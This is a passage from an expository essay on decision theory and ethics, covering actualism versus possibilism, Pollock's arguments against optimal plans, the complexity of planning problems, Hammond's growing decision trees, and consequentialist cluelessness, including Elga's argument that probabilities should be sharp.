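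Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, tries to rebut the main arguments for the thesis and suggests many uses for probabilities of one's own options. According to Vavova's summary in *Deliberation and prediction*, he holds that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences. Liu and Price defend the thesis by comparing it with the way people report their own beliefs. If someone asks whether you think it is raining, you answer by considering the weather rather than inspecting your mind. Likewise, if someone asks whether you will order tea, you can answer by deciding.

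Even if Levi is right, Alice can often predict whether she will drink, because his thesis concerns the options she is choosing among. If no resolution made today would keep her sober, staying sober isn't one of today's options, and she can predict her drinking as she would predict someone else's. If a resolution would certainly work, staying sober is part of what she is deciding, and it would be a mistake to decline because of a forecast that she could falsify by making up her mind. Securitism makes the same distinction. The hardest cases are those in between, where a resolution has some chance of holding. She can then treat making the resolution as the option and its success as an uncertain result, which is how she would use the threshold of 7/8.

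*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests a different limit, which applies to observers too. If a person is free to choose, it won't always be possible to predict what she will do, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she doesn't choose at random. An adviser applying actualism would then sometimes be unable to work out what to recommend.

### From facts to chances

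Actualists usually assume there is a fact about what a person would freely do. Portmore prefers to state actualism in terms of probabilities, because such facts may not exist. If a gambler passes up his turn with the dice, there may be no particular number he would have thrown.

*Probabilism* (2023) goes further and argues that freedom rules such facts out. If Stella is free to give or withhold an injection tomorrow, what she will do must remain unsettled until she acts, so it can't already be true that she would withhold it. Only statements about the chance that she would withhold it can be true today, and these chances help determine what she ought to do.

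Stella's patient needs two injections. Both together would cure him (worth 10), the first alone would harm him (−10), and with neither he would stay ill (0). If we weight these values by their chances, she should start only if the chance that she will finish is above ½. If instead the first injection alone would kill him, and the illness is so mild that a cure is only slightly better than no treatment, the threshold is close to 1. Most people will then agree with the actualist that she shouldn't start unless she is almost certain to finish. But if the illness will kill him tomorrow unless he is cured, the first injection alone can do him little harm, and the threshold is close to 0. It then seems that she should start even if she will probably fail to finish, as the possibilist says.

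This explains why different examples make different theories look right. Its argument about freedom is more contentious, since most people in the debate write as if someone can be free even when there are facts about what they would do. A maximiser can get the same thresholds from her own degrees of belief without taking a position on free will. Bad character can still reduce a person's duties. If Stella is so lazy that she has a one-in-a-million chance of finishing, she may have no duty to start, even when the patient is dying.

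*Actualism and Joint Harm* (Thieme 2025) extends the dispute to what it means to harm someone. Thieme argues that the leading accounts of harm and benefit assume actualism, which exposes them to objections that possibilism avoids. Suppose a man shoots a woman, and would have poisoned her if he had not shot her. If harming her means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been, the shooting may not count as harm, because she would have died anyway. A possibilist can compare the shooting with what would have happened if he had left her alone, which he could have done. Thieme defends a possibilist view of harm and benefit as part of a wider account of how harm and benefit give people reasons to act.

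## Plans too large to compare: from Pollock to 2026

Alice had only a few courses of action to compare, but she had trouble predicting what she would do. Someone planning a whole life has more possible plans than anyone could list. The philosopher John Pollock, who devised the ever-better wine example, wanted to build machines that plan for themselves, such as a rover exploring an unknown planet. He came to think that neither such machines nor people should look for a best plan. Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, argues that no definition of optimality makes finding an optimal plan the proper aim of rational choice.

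### Why acts come in groups

In *Against Optimality*, Pollock imagines a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Both loads would fit at once, but their combined weight might damage the springs. Suppose that delivering each metal adds 10 units of value, each trip subtracts 1, and carrying both loads together subtracts another 5 in expectation because of the risk to the springs.

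| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take the gold | 9 |
| Take the silver | 9 |
| Take both on one trip | 14 |
| Take the gold, then the silver | 18 |

An agent that compares single trips takes both metals at once, although two trips would be better. Pollock concludes that rational agents must choose among plans, and that an act can be rational merely because it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

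Pollock's conclusion goes further than his example supports. Taking the gold is worth 9 only if the agent ignores what it will do next. An agent who maximises step by step, and expects to come back for the silver, values the same trip at 18 and sets off with the gold. Pollock considers the possibility that acts have no definite value in isolation, in which case he says classical decision theory would not apply to them. But an agent's beliefs about its later acts supply the context needed to value the current one, as they do when it folds back a decision tree. The truck example is a good argument against myopic choice, and Pollock's case against optimal plans doesn't depend on it.

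### How an errand reverses a ranking

Pollock objects to the obvious rule for choosing between plans, which is to adopt the one with the highest expected value, because plans differ in scope. An office robot has to copy a document and take it to either of two offices. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, minus 1 for the journey to office 1 or 2 for the journey to office 2, so the two plans are worth 9 and 8. Doing both would be worth only 7, because the second copy is useless. Pollock says that two plans compete when doing both is worth less than doing at least one of them alone.

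Now suppose that recharging the robot's battery is worth 5. "Office 2, then recharge" is worth 13, so it still competes with "office 1" but now has the higher value. "Office 1, then recharge" is worth 14, but adding another errand worth 3 to the office 2 plan raises its value to 16. If an agent may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher value, the robot may never adopt any.

Banning plans that combine unrelated errands would exclude the best plan for the truck, which combines two unrelated deliveries. Sorting plans into groups of rivals and choosing the best from each group doesn't work either, because two plans can both compete with a third without competing with each other. Pollock's example is a wedding that needs one borrowed thing and one blue thing. A borrowed brooch competes with a scarf that is both borrowed and blue, and the scarf competes with a blue hat, but the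 brooch and the hat go together.

### Plans that cover everything

Adding an errand can improve a plan only if the plan has room for it. A universal plan has no room, because it specifies what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence. Savage also considered such contingent plans for a whole life before he turned to small worlds. Any two universal plans conflict in some situation, so the agent has to choose one, and Pollock grants that comparing them by expected value seems plausible at first.

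Pollock rejects universal plans because nobody could construct one. If an agent distinguishes situations by just 300 yes-or-no properties, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10⁹⁰, and a universal plan needs an instruction for each. Pollock cites an estimate that the universe contains about 10⁷⁸ elementary particles. In *Locally Global Planning*, Pollock (2000) reaches the same number of possibilities when an agent tries to combine small plans into larger ones. If the agent has 300 small plans for different goals and can include or leave out each one, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

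Researchers in artificial intelligence had already argued about this after Marcel Schoppers proposed universal plans for machines in 1987. According to Chapman's reply to Matthew Ginsberg, Ginsberg objected that such plans would grow exponentially with the number of possible states. But a universal plan can also be a program that works out each act when the situation arises. Such a program can be short but may take far too long to run, whereas a complete table of instructions is quick to consult but enormous. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* points out that constructing a universal plan is trivial if either time or memory is unlimited.

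A large number of situations doesn't always make the best plan hard to find. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks and a button for each. Pressing a button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove that block. The agent gets $100 for every block removed. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The agent can press a button up to 300 times, and between presses it can pay $1 to see which blocks remain.

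The best plan is to press each button once and never look. A first press succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53. If a block is still there after one press, it must be greasy, and a second press is worth only $10 − $2 = $8. With 300 presses for 300 blocks, each repeat takes the place of a first press on another block, and looking could only help the agent decide which presses to repeat. There are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states, because each block may be greasy or not, and still on the table or not. Everyone Pollock asked found the plan quickly, though none of the planning programs he had surveyed could. He explains that a planner need only consider the states its chosen plan might lead to.

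### Improving one master plan

Pollock's alternative, locally global planning, starts with whatever plan the agent already has and tries to improve it. The agent's master plan consists of all the small plans it has adopted but not yet carried out, and covers only the situations those plans mention. Thirty plans of ten steps each give 300 instructions, whereas a universal plan covering the same conditions could need 2³⁰⁰.

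1. The agent starts with an empty master plan, M.
2. It thinks of a change, C. It might add a small plan, drop one, or do several such things at once. Usually it has a goal in mind and works backwards from the goal to something it can already do.
3. It estimates how much the change would add, which is EV(M after the change) − EV(M). Pollock calls this the marginal expected value of the change.
4. If the result is positive, it makes the change. Otherwise it keeps M as it is.
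5. It goes back to step 2. Whenever it has to act, it follows the master plan it has at the time.

This solves the office robot's problem. Adding the trip to office 1 to an empty master plan raises the plan's value by 9, and adding recharging raises it by another 5. Replacing the trip to office 1 with a trip to office 2 would lower the value by 1, however many errands the master plan contains.

Step 3 could still be a huge calculation. Pollock thinks a sophisticated agent might have 1,000 small plans and a master plan of 10,000 steps. He therefore lets it assume that its plans don't affect one another until it finds a reason to think they do. On this assumption, a new plan adds its own expected value to the master plan's. The agent then watches for exceptions. For example, recharging a battery is worth little if another plan will soon replace the battery, and vanilla ice cream is less enjoyable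 after a dill pickle. When the agent finds such a conflict, it tries changing the order of the steps or adding a precaution before it gives up either plan.

Some improvements require several changes at once. Suppose the master plan is to carry the gold and silver together, which is worth 14. Replacing the joint trip with a trip for either metal alone reduces the value to 9, but replacing it with two separate trips, one for each metal, raises the value to 18. Pollock's rule allows this change, but an agent that never thinks of it will keep the worse plan. Pollock says a complete theory must explain how agents find changes worth considering, but he only tentatively sketches how they might.

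The economist Herbert Simon proposed that agents satisfice, which means accepting any plan that reaches a set threshold. A satisficer is content with that plan even if it later discovers a better one. Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing, and replaces it when it finds an improvement. Being willing to switch is usually an advantage, but an agent with a bottle of wine that keeps improving might never open it.

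### Whether a best plan exists anyway

In *The logical foundations of decision-theoretic planning in autonomous agents*, Pollock claims that we can't define optimality for plans, and that even if we could, it would be unreasonable to require rational agents to find optimal ones. His figure of 2³⁰⁰ supports only the second claim. An agent with finitely many choices, acts and possible signals has finitely many contingent plans, so Savage's first theorem still guarantees it a best one. The improvements to the robot's plan also come to an end, because each errand fills a gap and a complete plan has no gaps. The example shows that we shouldn't rank unfinished plans as though they were complete.

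Pollock argues that optimality makes sense only in toy problems, where someone has selected the relevant acts and conditions in advance. In the real world, he says, plans can be as complex as we like, and anyone who can construct one plan for a goal can typically construct infinitely many. An agent that uses ordinary logic to reason about its surroundings will never finish drawing conclusions, so it may keep finding better master plans without limit. Even if a best plan existed, the agent could not know it had found it until its reasoning ended.

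But infinitely many descriptions don't always give infinitely many plans, because two descriptions that lead to the same act in every situation describe the same contingent plan. To show that no plan is best, Pollock needs an agent with infinitely many different things to do, or one whose future has no end. He comes closer to this in his 2000 paper, where he argues that no date is a natural place to stop planning, because an agent has some chance of surviving to any date, and very large gains or losses late in life could determine which plan is better. But with finitely many acts at each stage and limited stakes, a steady risk of death would still guarantee a best plan, as Blackwell's discounting does. For an agent with a limited life and limited options, Pollock gives good reasons not to aim at the best plan, but he doesn't show that no best plan exists.

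Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, also treats ideal and limited agents separately. He argues that the game theorist's concept of a strategy already accounts for the plans of ideal agents. Agents with limited powers also have to construct the decision problem, and this is as important as finding the best move in it.

### What an algorithm can work out

By Pollock's figures, listing every situation takes too long. Computer scientists have proved results that apply to every method an agent might use, not just listing. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied how the work of finding the best plan grows with the size of the problem. They considered problems like Blackwell's, with finitely many states and acts and known probabilities.

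| What the agent observes | What it must find | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state at every step | A rule from states to acts | Polynomial time (P-complete) |
| Incomplete signals, for a limited number of steps | A rule from past signals to acts | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing, for a limited number of steps | A fixed sequence | NP-complete |

Methods were already known for solving the problem in the first row in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis added that it is among the hardest problems of this kind, so sharing the work among many processors probably wouldn't speed it up much.

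For incomplete signals, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis limited the number of steps to the number of states. A problem is PSPACE-complete if a computer can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem solvable within such a limit. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for these problems or for the NP-complete problem in the last row, but nobody has proved it. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent probably couldn't carry out the best plan efficiently, even after unlimited calculation in advance.

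Even the first result is little help to Pollock's agent, because it measures size by the number of states, and 300 yes-or-no properties give 2³⁰⁰ states. All three results are about finding the best plan, which does exist in every case with a limited number of steps.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon removed the limit on the number of steps. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), they proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every problem with incomplete observation, whether some plan has a probability of success above a given threshold. They adapted an earlier result about machines that read a string of letters and change state at random. No algorithm can always determine whether some string gives such a machine more than a certain chance of ending in an accepting state. Each letter can be treated as an act, which makes a string a plan for an agent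 that observes nothing.

One could try every finite plan in turn. This search will eventually find a plan that exceeds the threshold if one exists. Otherwise it will never end, and in general nobody can tell whether to continue. This supports Pollock's point that an agent may never know whether a better plan remains. Still, the theorem excludes only a method that works for every problem, and people can solve many problems easily.

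Undecidability doesn't settle whether a best plan exists, either. Suppose a machine becomes ready with probability ½ each time an agent waits, then stays ready, and the agent can't see whether it is ready. The agent can press "go" once, which succeeds only if the machine is ready. If the agent waits n times before pressing, it succeeds with probability 1 − (½)ⁿ. Waiting once more is always better, so no plan is best, even though the problem is simple enough to solve completely on paper.

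In other cases, the problem is undecidable even though a best plan exists. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan's discounted reward exceeds a given number. Blackwell's argument guarantees a best plan in these problems, and an algorithm can calculate its value as accurately as we like by ignoring the distant future. A sufficiently accurate calculation will therefore settle the question unless that value exactly equals the given number, in which case the algorithm may run for ever. In practice, the time these calculations take is a more serious obstacle than undecidability.

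### Cutting the tree short

The usual way to deal with a tree that is too large is to look only part of the way ahead. In his January 2026 paper, Hammond asks what expected-utility maximisation can still mean for an agent who does this. The agent cuts off some branches and gives each cut a number, which Hammond calls a subjective evaluation. This number estimates the expected utility the agent would have found by folding back the missing part, had it been able to. The agent then folds back the rest of the tree, treating these numbers like the utilities of ordinary end points.

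Chess programs do something similar when they assign values to positions several moves ahead. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays many simulated games from a position, choosing moves partly at random, and uses the average result to estimate the position's value. Hammond notes that AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, combines this search with a neural network.

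We can calculate how much harm poor estimates might do. Suppose every estimate is within e of the true value. Folding back takes averages and maxima, which can't increase the largest error, so all the calculated values are also within e. At worst, the agent overrates the act it chooses by e and underrates the best act by e, so it loses at most 2e on that choice. Over k choices its expected loss is at most 2ek, which is 2 units for a hundred choices with estimates accurate to within 0.01. Step-by-step maximisation then does almost as well as the best plan, though the agent may not follow that plan.

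### Trees that grow

This calculation assumes that the full tree exists and that the agent only lacks the time to fold it back. Hammond also considers trees that acquire branches nobody had thought of, which he calls enlivened trees. His main example is the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. In Homer, the sorceress Kirke advises Odysseus before he sets sail. Economists, including Hammond in 1976, had treated the story as an example of changing tastes, but he now treats it as a succession of decision trees.

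| Tree | What it adds | Best course |
|---|---|---|
| Naive sailor's | Nothing beyond two routes | Pass near the island and arrive early |
| Sophisticated sailor's | Anyone who hears the Sirens will stay and die | Avoid the island and arrive late |
| Kirke's first | Everyone can plug their ears with wax | Pass near the island with wax |
| Kirke's final | The crew can tie Odysseus to the mast with his ears open | Pass near the island, hear the singing and survive |

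A naive sailor can follow the best plan in his decision tree perfectly and still die. He can't prevent this by conditioning his beliefs on evidence, because he never assigned a probability to the Sirens' existence. Kirke adds new events and consequences to the problem, including death on the island and the pleasure of hearing the singing.

Hammond sees nothing to say about a possibility that an agent hasn't considered at all. An agent that could model the possibility fully would have a larger ordinary tree. He is interested in agents between these extremes, who know their model is incomplete and can partly allow for this. Such an agent might add a chance point to an existing branch, where things continue as expected with some probability and otherwise take a different course, to which the agent assigns only a rough value.

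A village well, one of Hammond's examples, illustrates this. An agency wants to deepen the well and calculates a benefit of 10 units. It then realises that drawing more water might affect neighbouring villages in ways it hasn't studied. Suppose it assigns a probability of q to some harm of this kind and values the outcome at −30 if that happens. The expected value of deepening the well is now 10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q, which is better than doing nothing only if q is below ¼. It may be worth paying for a groundwater survey first.

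Hammond suggests this kind of reasoning may help justify caution about decisions we can't undo. He cites the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who argued in 1974 that we should adjust the expected benefits of an irreversible decision for the options it removes. This gives some support to the precautionary principle, which advises against potentially harmful actions while scientists still disagree about the danger. But the agency still has to weigh the possible harm against the benefit of the water.

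A single decision tree isn't enough for an agent like this, so Hammond recommends a repeating cycle. After each choice, the agent removes the parts of the tree it can no longer reach and uses the time and effort this saves to add detail to the rest. It then chooses the act with the highest expected value in the new tree.

Failing to remodel can be disastrous even for an expert. In 2006 the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move while playing the computer program Deep Fritz. He said afterwards that he had worked out the line five moves earlier and had rechecked it repeatedly. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become fixated on a mistaken model of the game, so he couldn't find the checkmate by recalculating within that model.

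### What remains of maximisation

Within each tree, Hammond's agent still maximises expected utility. To keep its old utilities when new consequences appear, it only has to hold the utilities of two familiar consequences fixed, which sets the scale. If arriving late stays at 0 and arriving early at 1, Odysseus can find the utility of hearing the Sirens and surviving by comparing that outcome with gambles.

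The old probabilities can also survive in a modified form. Suppose a sailor gave calm weather a probability of 0.6 and a storm 0.4. He then learns of a third possibility and gives it 0.2. If he reduces the others to 0.48 and 0.32, their ratio is still 3 to 2, so he assigns them the same probabilities as before, given that the new possibility doesn't occur. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism.

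Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticised the principle. For instance, the news might come from someone whose knowledge of the sea also gives the sailor reason to expect a storm, so the old ratio should change. Hammond replies that their exceptions show the limits of considering only the kinds of growth and cutting in his framework, where all probabilities are positive. This restriction protects his result but leaves out some of the ways a new idea can change what people believe.

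An investor may need to estimate only a few numbers about a future she can't describe in detail. In a simplified version of one of Hammond's models, she chooses an amount b to save, and her later loss is ½S(b* − b)², where b* is the amount that turns out to be ideal and S determines how much she loses by missing it. New goods may appear, so she knows neither number. If both are random, the best b is the average of S × b* divided by the average of S. Suppose S = 1 and b* = 10 are as likely as S = 3 and b* = 20. She should save (½ × 10 + ½ × 60)/2 = 17.5, which is more than the average ideal amount of 15, because a miss of the same size causes three times the loss in the second case.

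Hammond also disagrees with Simon about where satisficing belongs. He thinks an agent should settle for a good enough model and then choose the best act in it. But someone still has to decide when a model is good enough. A more detailed model takes longer to build, and its benefits are hard to know beforehand.

This account does not guarantee that the numbers at the cuts are sensible. A sailor who optimistically assigns a high value to landing on an unknown island maximises expected utility by going there. Hammond accepts that full rationality would require an agent to have good grounds for its utilities, probabilities and evaluations, and that expected-utility maximisation alone does not require this.

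The results about whole plans also become weaker. In a fixed tree, an agent who folds back carries out a plan that was best from the start. If the tree changes after every choice, the agent's first plan may omit the acts that later turn out best, and its last plan may contain acts the agent couldn't have described at the start. Hammond argues that his cycle is the best procedure for such an agent, but his extension of the case for maximising expected utility applies to one tree at a time and doesn't prove that the choices made in successive trees together form a best life. He also assumes that each tree is finite and stops growing after finitely many stages.

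Changes in the agent herself are harder to include. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what she couldn't have learned without it and changes her deeply, as having a child may. Hammond thinks a growing tree can represent an experience that only teaches her something, because such an experience changes the possible events or their probabilities. If the experience also changes what she values, the tree needs a way to compare her life by her old and new standards, which was Bricker's problem too. Hammond suggests that some economists might treat her identity as another characteristic that can vary, but leaves the details for later work.

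## Long-run effects nobody can foresee, from 2000

The agency in Hammond's example could pay for a survey to find out whether deepening a well might harm neighbouring villages, but no survey could reveal an act's effects centuries later. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that these distant effects leave consequentialists with no idea what they ought to do.

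### How small acts change who exists

*The Cluelessness Objection* (Chappell, 2023) adapts an example from Lenman in which a doctor many centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The rescue seems clearly good, but its overall consequences are disastrous.

Even trivial acts can have such effects. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves imagines someone stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of both their journeys, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The different child who is born then does different things, which in turn affect which children other people have.

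According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, Lenman's argument begins with the claim that acts that affect who will exist normally have vast effects that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and a great many trivial acts help to bring such acts about. The foreseeable consequences are therefore only "a drop in the ocean". In Chappell's reconstruction, Lenman then argues that if consequentialism is true, what we ought to do depends mostly on effects we know nothing about. But an adequate ethical theory must be able to guide action, so consequentialism isn't adequate.

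G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act may fade with time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. The old lady's case shows why this is unlikely. Greaves also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will balance out. Suppose each later difference between helping her and walking on is worth 1 unit, is equally likely to be good or bad, and is independent of the others. After n differences, their total will on average be about 0.8 × √n units from zero, which is 8 units for a hundred differences and 80 for ten thousand. If the foreseeable benefit of helping is 1 unit, ten thousand later differences have a 49.6% chance of making helping the worse choice.

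### Cancelling in expectation

Greaves accepts that we can hardly ever tell which of two acts will actually turn out better. But a consequentialist who goes by expected consequences doesn't need to know this. Let E₁ and E₂ be two possible futures, worth v₁ and v₂, and suppose that one has an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Perhaps helping the old lady would lead to E₁ and walking on to E₂, or perhaps it would be the other way round. For every story in which helping produces the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. If we give each possibility a probability of ½, these futures contribute

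½(v₁ − v₂) + ½(v₂ − v₁) = 0

to the difference between the expected values of the two acts, however terrible the dictator. The unforeseeable effects almost certainly won't cancel in fact, but they do cancel in expectation. Helping therefore remains better by 1 unit.

Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the probability that its cover is red seems to be ½ if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much lower if you list each possible colour separately.

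Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. Nobody knows exactly how to restrict it, but giving it up altogether would undermine ordinary science. Interpreting a medical trial, for example, requires assumptions about what was probable before the trial, and statisticians usually start by favouring no hypothesis. The two stories about the dictator match in every detail, so it would be arbitrary to think one more likely.

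Lenman also argued that a consequentialist's reason to save one life must be extremely weak, because so much is at stake in the unforeseeable effects. Chappell answers that the value of saving a life doesn't shrink because other things matter more. Lenman's conclusion would follow if the strength of a reason depended on how likely an act was to have the best outcome. But on that view, saving one life for certain would be better than a 10% chance of saving a million, because it would have the better outcome nine times out of ten.

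### When the evidence points both ways

The cancelling argument works in what Greaves calls simple cases, where we have no reason to connect a distant effect with one act rather than another. In complex cases, we have some reasons to expect the long-run effects of one act to be much better, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with what they give. One charity they favour distributes bednets to protect people from malaria. The usual estimate of its value counts the deaths it prevents among children under five. But preventing these deaths also changes the size of the population, because the survivors may have children and parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad.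 Emily Clough has also suggested that governments may provide fewer health services when outsiders pay for them. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the children.

The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments that the world is overpopulated don't mirror the arguments that it is underpopulated. No plausible rule gives a claim a probability of ½ whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

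Chappell would keep the original estimate of one life saved until someone offers a better one. This is reasonable if the long-run effects are wholly unknown, but in complex cases we have evidence about them, and counting them as zero is harder to justify. Chappell's more convincing practical advice is that someone giving a few hundred dollars may do best to ignore the question, while someone directing billions should probably investigate it.

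Greaves tentatively represents a clueless agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Suppose that a donation has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit and that the agent has two functions. On one, the expected long-run effects are worth another 5, and on the other they are worth −3. Donating is then worth 6 or −2, and keeping the money is worth 0. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

- Under the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better according to every function. The agent may donate or keep the money.
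- Under the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better according to any function. The agent may do neither.
- Under the supervaluational rule, whether an act is permissible is indeterminate if the functions disagree about it, as they do about both options here.

Greaves finds the third rule the most promising if people's distress about such choices is justified. Under the liberal rule, the donor can simply pick either option, as if donating and keeping the money were equally good. But they aren't. If they were, adding half a unit to the value of keeping the money would make it the better choice, whereas here the functions would still rank the two options differently.

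This kind of uncertainty may leave a person with no best life plan. Greaves notes that people face complex cases when they choose a degree or a job, or decide whether to have children, and such choices make up much of a life plan. Savage's theorem guarantees a best plan among finitely many only if the agent can compare any two. Here, one plan may be better according to some functions and worse according to others, so perhaps no plan is at least as good as every other. With finitely many plans, at least one always passes the liberal test, but it is best only in the weaker sense that no other plan is definitely better. The restrictive rule may permit no plan.

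Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches a formal account of cluelessness that does not use imprecise probabilities. Greaves admits that a rational agent might settle on a single probability function and maximise expected value. She also observes that most people make everyday decisions on inconclusive evidence without much distress, so donors may be wrong to find their uncertainty so troubling.

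### Two bets and a certain gain

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities. He describes a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers would say that the evidence supports no single probability that the next object will be toothpaste, only a range such as 10% to 80%.

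Elga gives an agent the same range for rain tomorrow and offers it two bets, one immediately after the other. The agent cares only about money. It knows in advance that both offers are coming and that its opinion about the rain won't change between them.

| Choice | Rain | No rain | Expected value if rain is 10% likely | Expected value if rain is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
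| Bet B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the probability of rain is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. Bet B is worth 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. An agent with any single probability therefore wants at least one of the bets. But an agent with the whole range finds each bet, considered separately, better than nothing on some probabilities and worse on others. The liberal rule then permits it to refuse A and, a moment later, B, which leaves it with nothing when taking both would have given it $5 for certain.

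Elga thinks that no perfectly rational agent would do this, but Isaac Levi had already accepted that one might. Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would refuse bets on both sides of a question even at favourable odds. Seidenfeld replied that cowards may be rational.

The agent could avoid the problem by following a stricter rule, such as betting as if the probability were 45%, the middle of its range. A would then be worth $3.75 and B $1.25, so the agent would take both. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would also have to be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to fix a probability, it should be too vague to fix a price.

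Another solution is to apply the liberal rule to the whole series of bets. Taking both bets is better than taking neither on every probability, so the rule forbids refusing both but permits the other three plans. However, once the agent has refused A, only the decision about B remains, and the liberal rule applied to that decision alone permits it to refuse again. To avoid this, the agent must treat its earlier refusal as a reason to accept B, much as McClennen's resolute agent sticks to a plan. An agent with the same beliefs who had never been offered A would still be free to refuse B. Hammond would object that the two agents now face the same choice.

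Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that an agent can also avoid the loss by predicting its own choices. Suppose it judges each option by its lowest expected value within the range. If it has accepted A, adding B raises that value from −$5 to $5, so it will accept B. If it has refused A, B's lowest expected value is −$7.50, so it will refuse B. It can therefore predict that accepting A leads to a certain $5 and refusing A leads to nothing, so it accepts A. Prediction may not help an agent that follows the liberal rule. If such an agent expects to refuse B whether or not it accepts A, it must judge A by itself, and may refuse it.

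Elga notes that the rule of going by the lowest expected value sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and offers a bet that wins $15 if the coin matches the weather (heads with rain, or tails with no rain) and loses $10 otherwise. If the agent doesn't see the coin, it has an even chance of winning whatever the probability of rain, so the bet is worth $2.50. If it sees heads, it wins only if it rains, and the lowest expected value is −$7.50. If it sees tails, it wins only if it stays dry, and the lowest expected value is −$5. It would therefore refuse the bet whichever side it saw. Knowing this, it would pay up to $2.50 not to see the coin before deciding.

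The plan to look at the coin and bet anyway is worth as much as betting without looking, but the agent wouldn't carry it out. So imprecise probabilities can make an agent abandon a plan that was among the best at the start, even when the decision tree is finite and the agent has constant tastes and a good memory.

Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of choices. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also defends imprecise probabilities against Elga's argument.

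Effective altruists still discuss the two bets because of an argument about outcomes an agent hasn't thought of, like the missing branches in Hammond's trees. According to this argument from unawareness, someone who wants to benefit everyone impartially has no justification for preferring any act to any other. A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, dismisses the argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities, which the post rejects, as Elga does. But if an agent with imprecise probabilities can secure the $5 by looking ahead, the two bets don't refute the argument from unawareness. And even if rational agents must have precise probabilities, Elga's argument doesn't determine which ones they should adopt when they can't list the possibilities.

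### A standard and a way of deciding

Consequentialists can also reply that their principle is a standard for what makes acts right, not a procedure for choosing them, a distinction that R. Eugene Bales drew in 1971. On this view, Lenman's argument shows that we can't identify the right act, but there may still be one.

Peter Railton developed the distinction in 1984 with the example of Juan, who makes an extra trip to see his wife when she is feeling low. The fare would do more good if he gave it to a charity that digs wells, so the trip may be wrong by the consequentialist standard. But if Juan were the kind of man who wouldn't make it, he might do less good over his whole life. He may therefore have the character a consequentialist would want him to have, even though it sometimes leads him to act wrongly.

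Chappell supports this defence with the example of a magic lever that you must push left or right. The fate of the world depends on your choice, but you have no evidence about which direction is safe. It would be odd to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world, and holds that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles people who believe in an external world.

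These replies may save the theory from refutation, but nobody can use them to choose. Adopting a procedure, or developing a character like Juan's, also has effects that last for centuries. A consequentialist who recommends one procedure over another can't know that it will have the best results, so she has to go by expected results after all.

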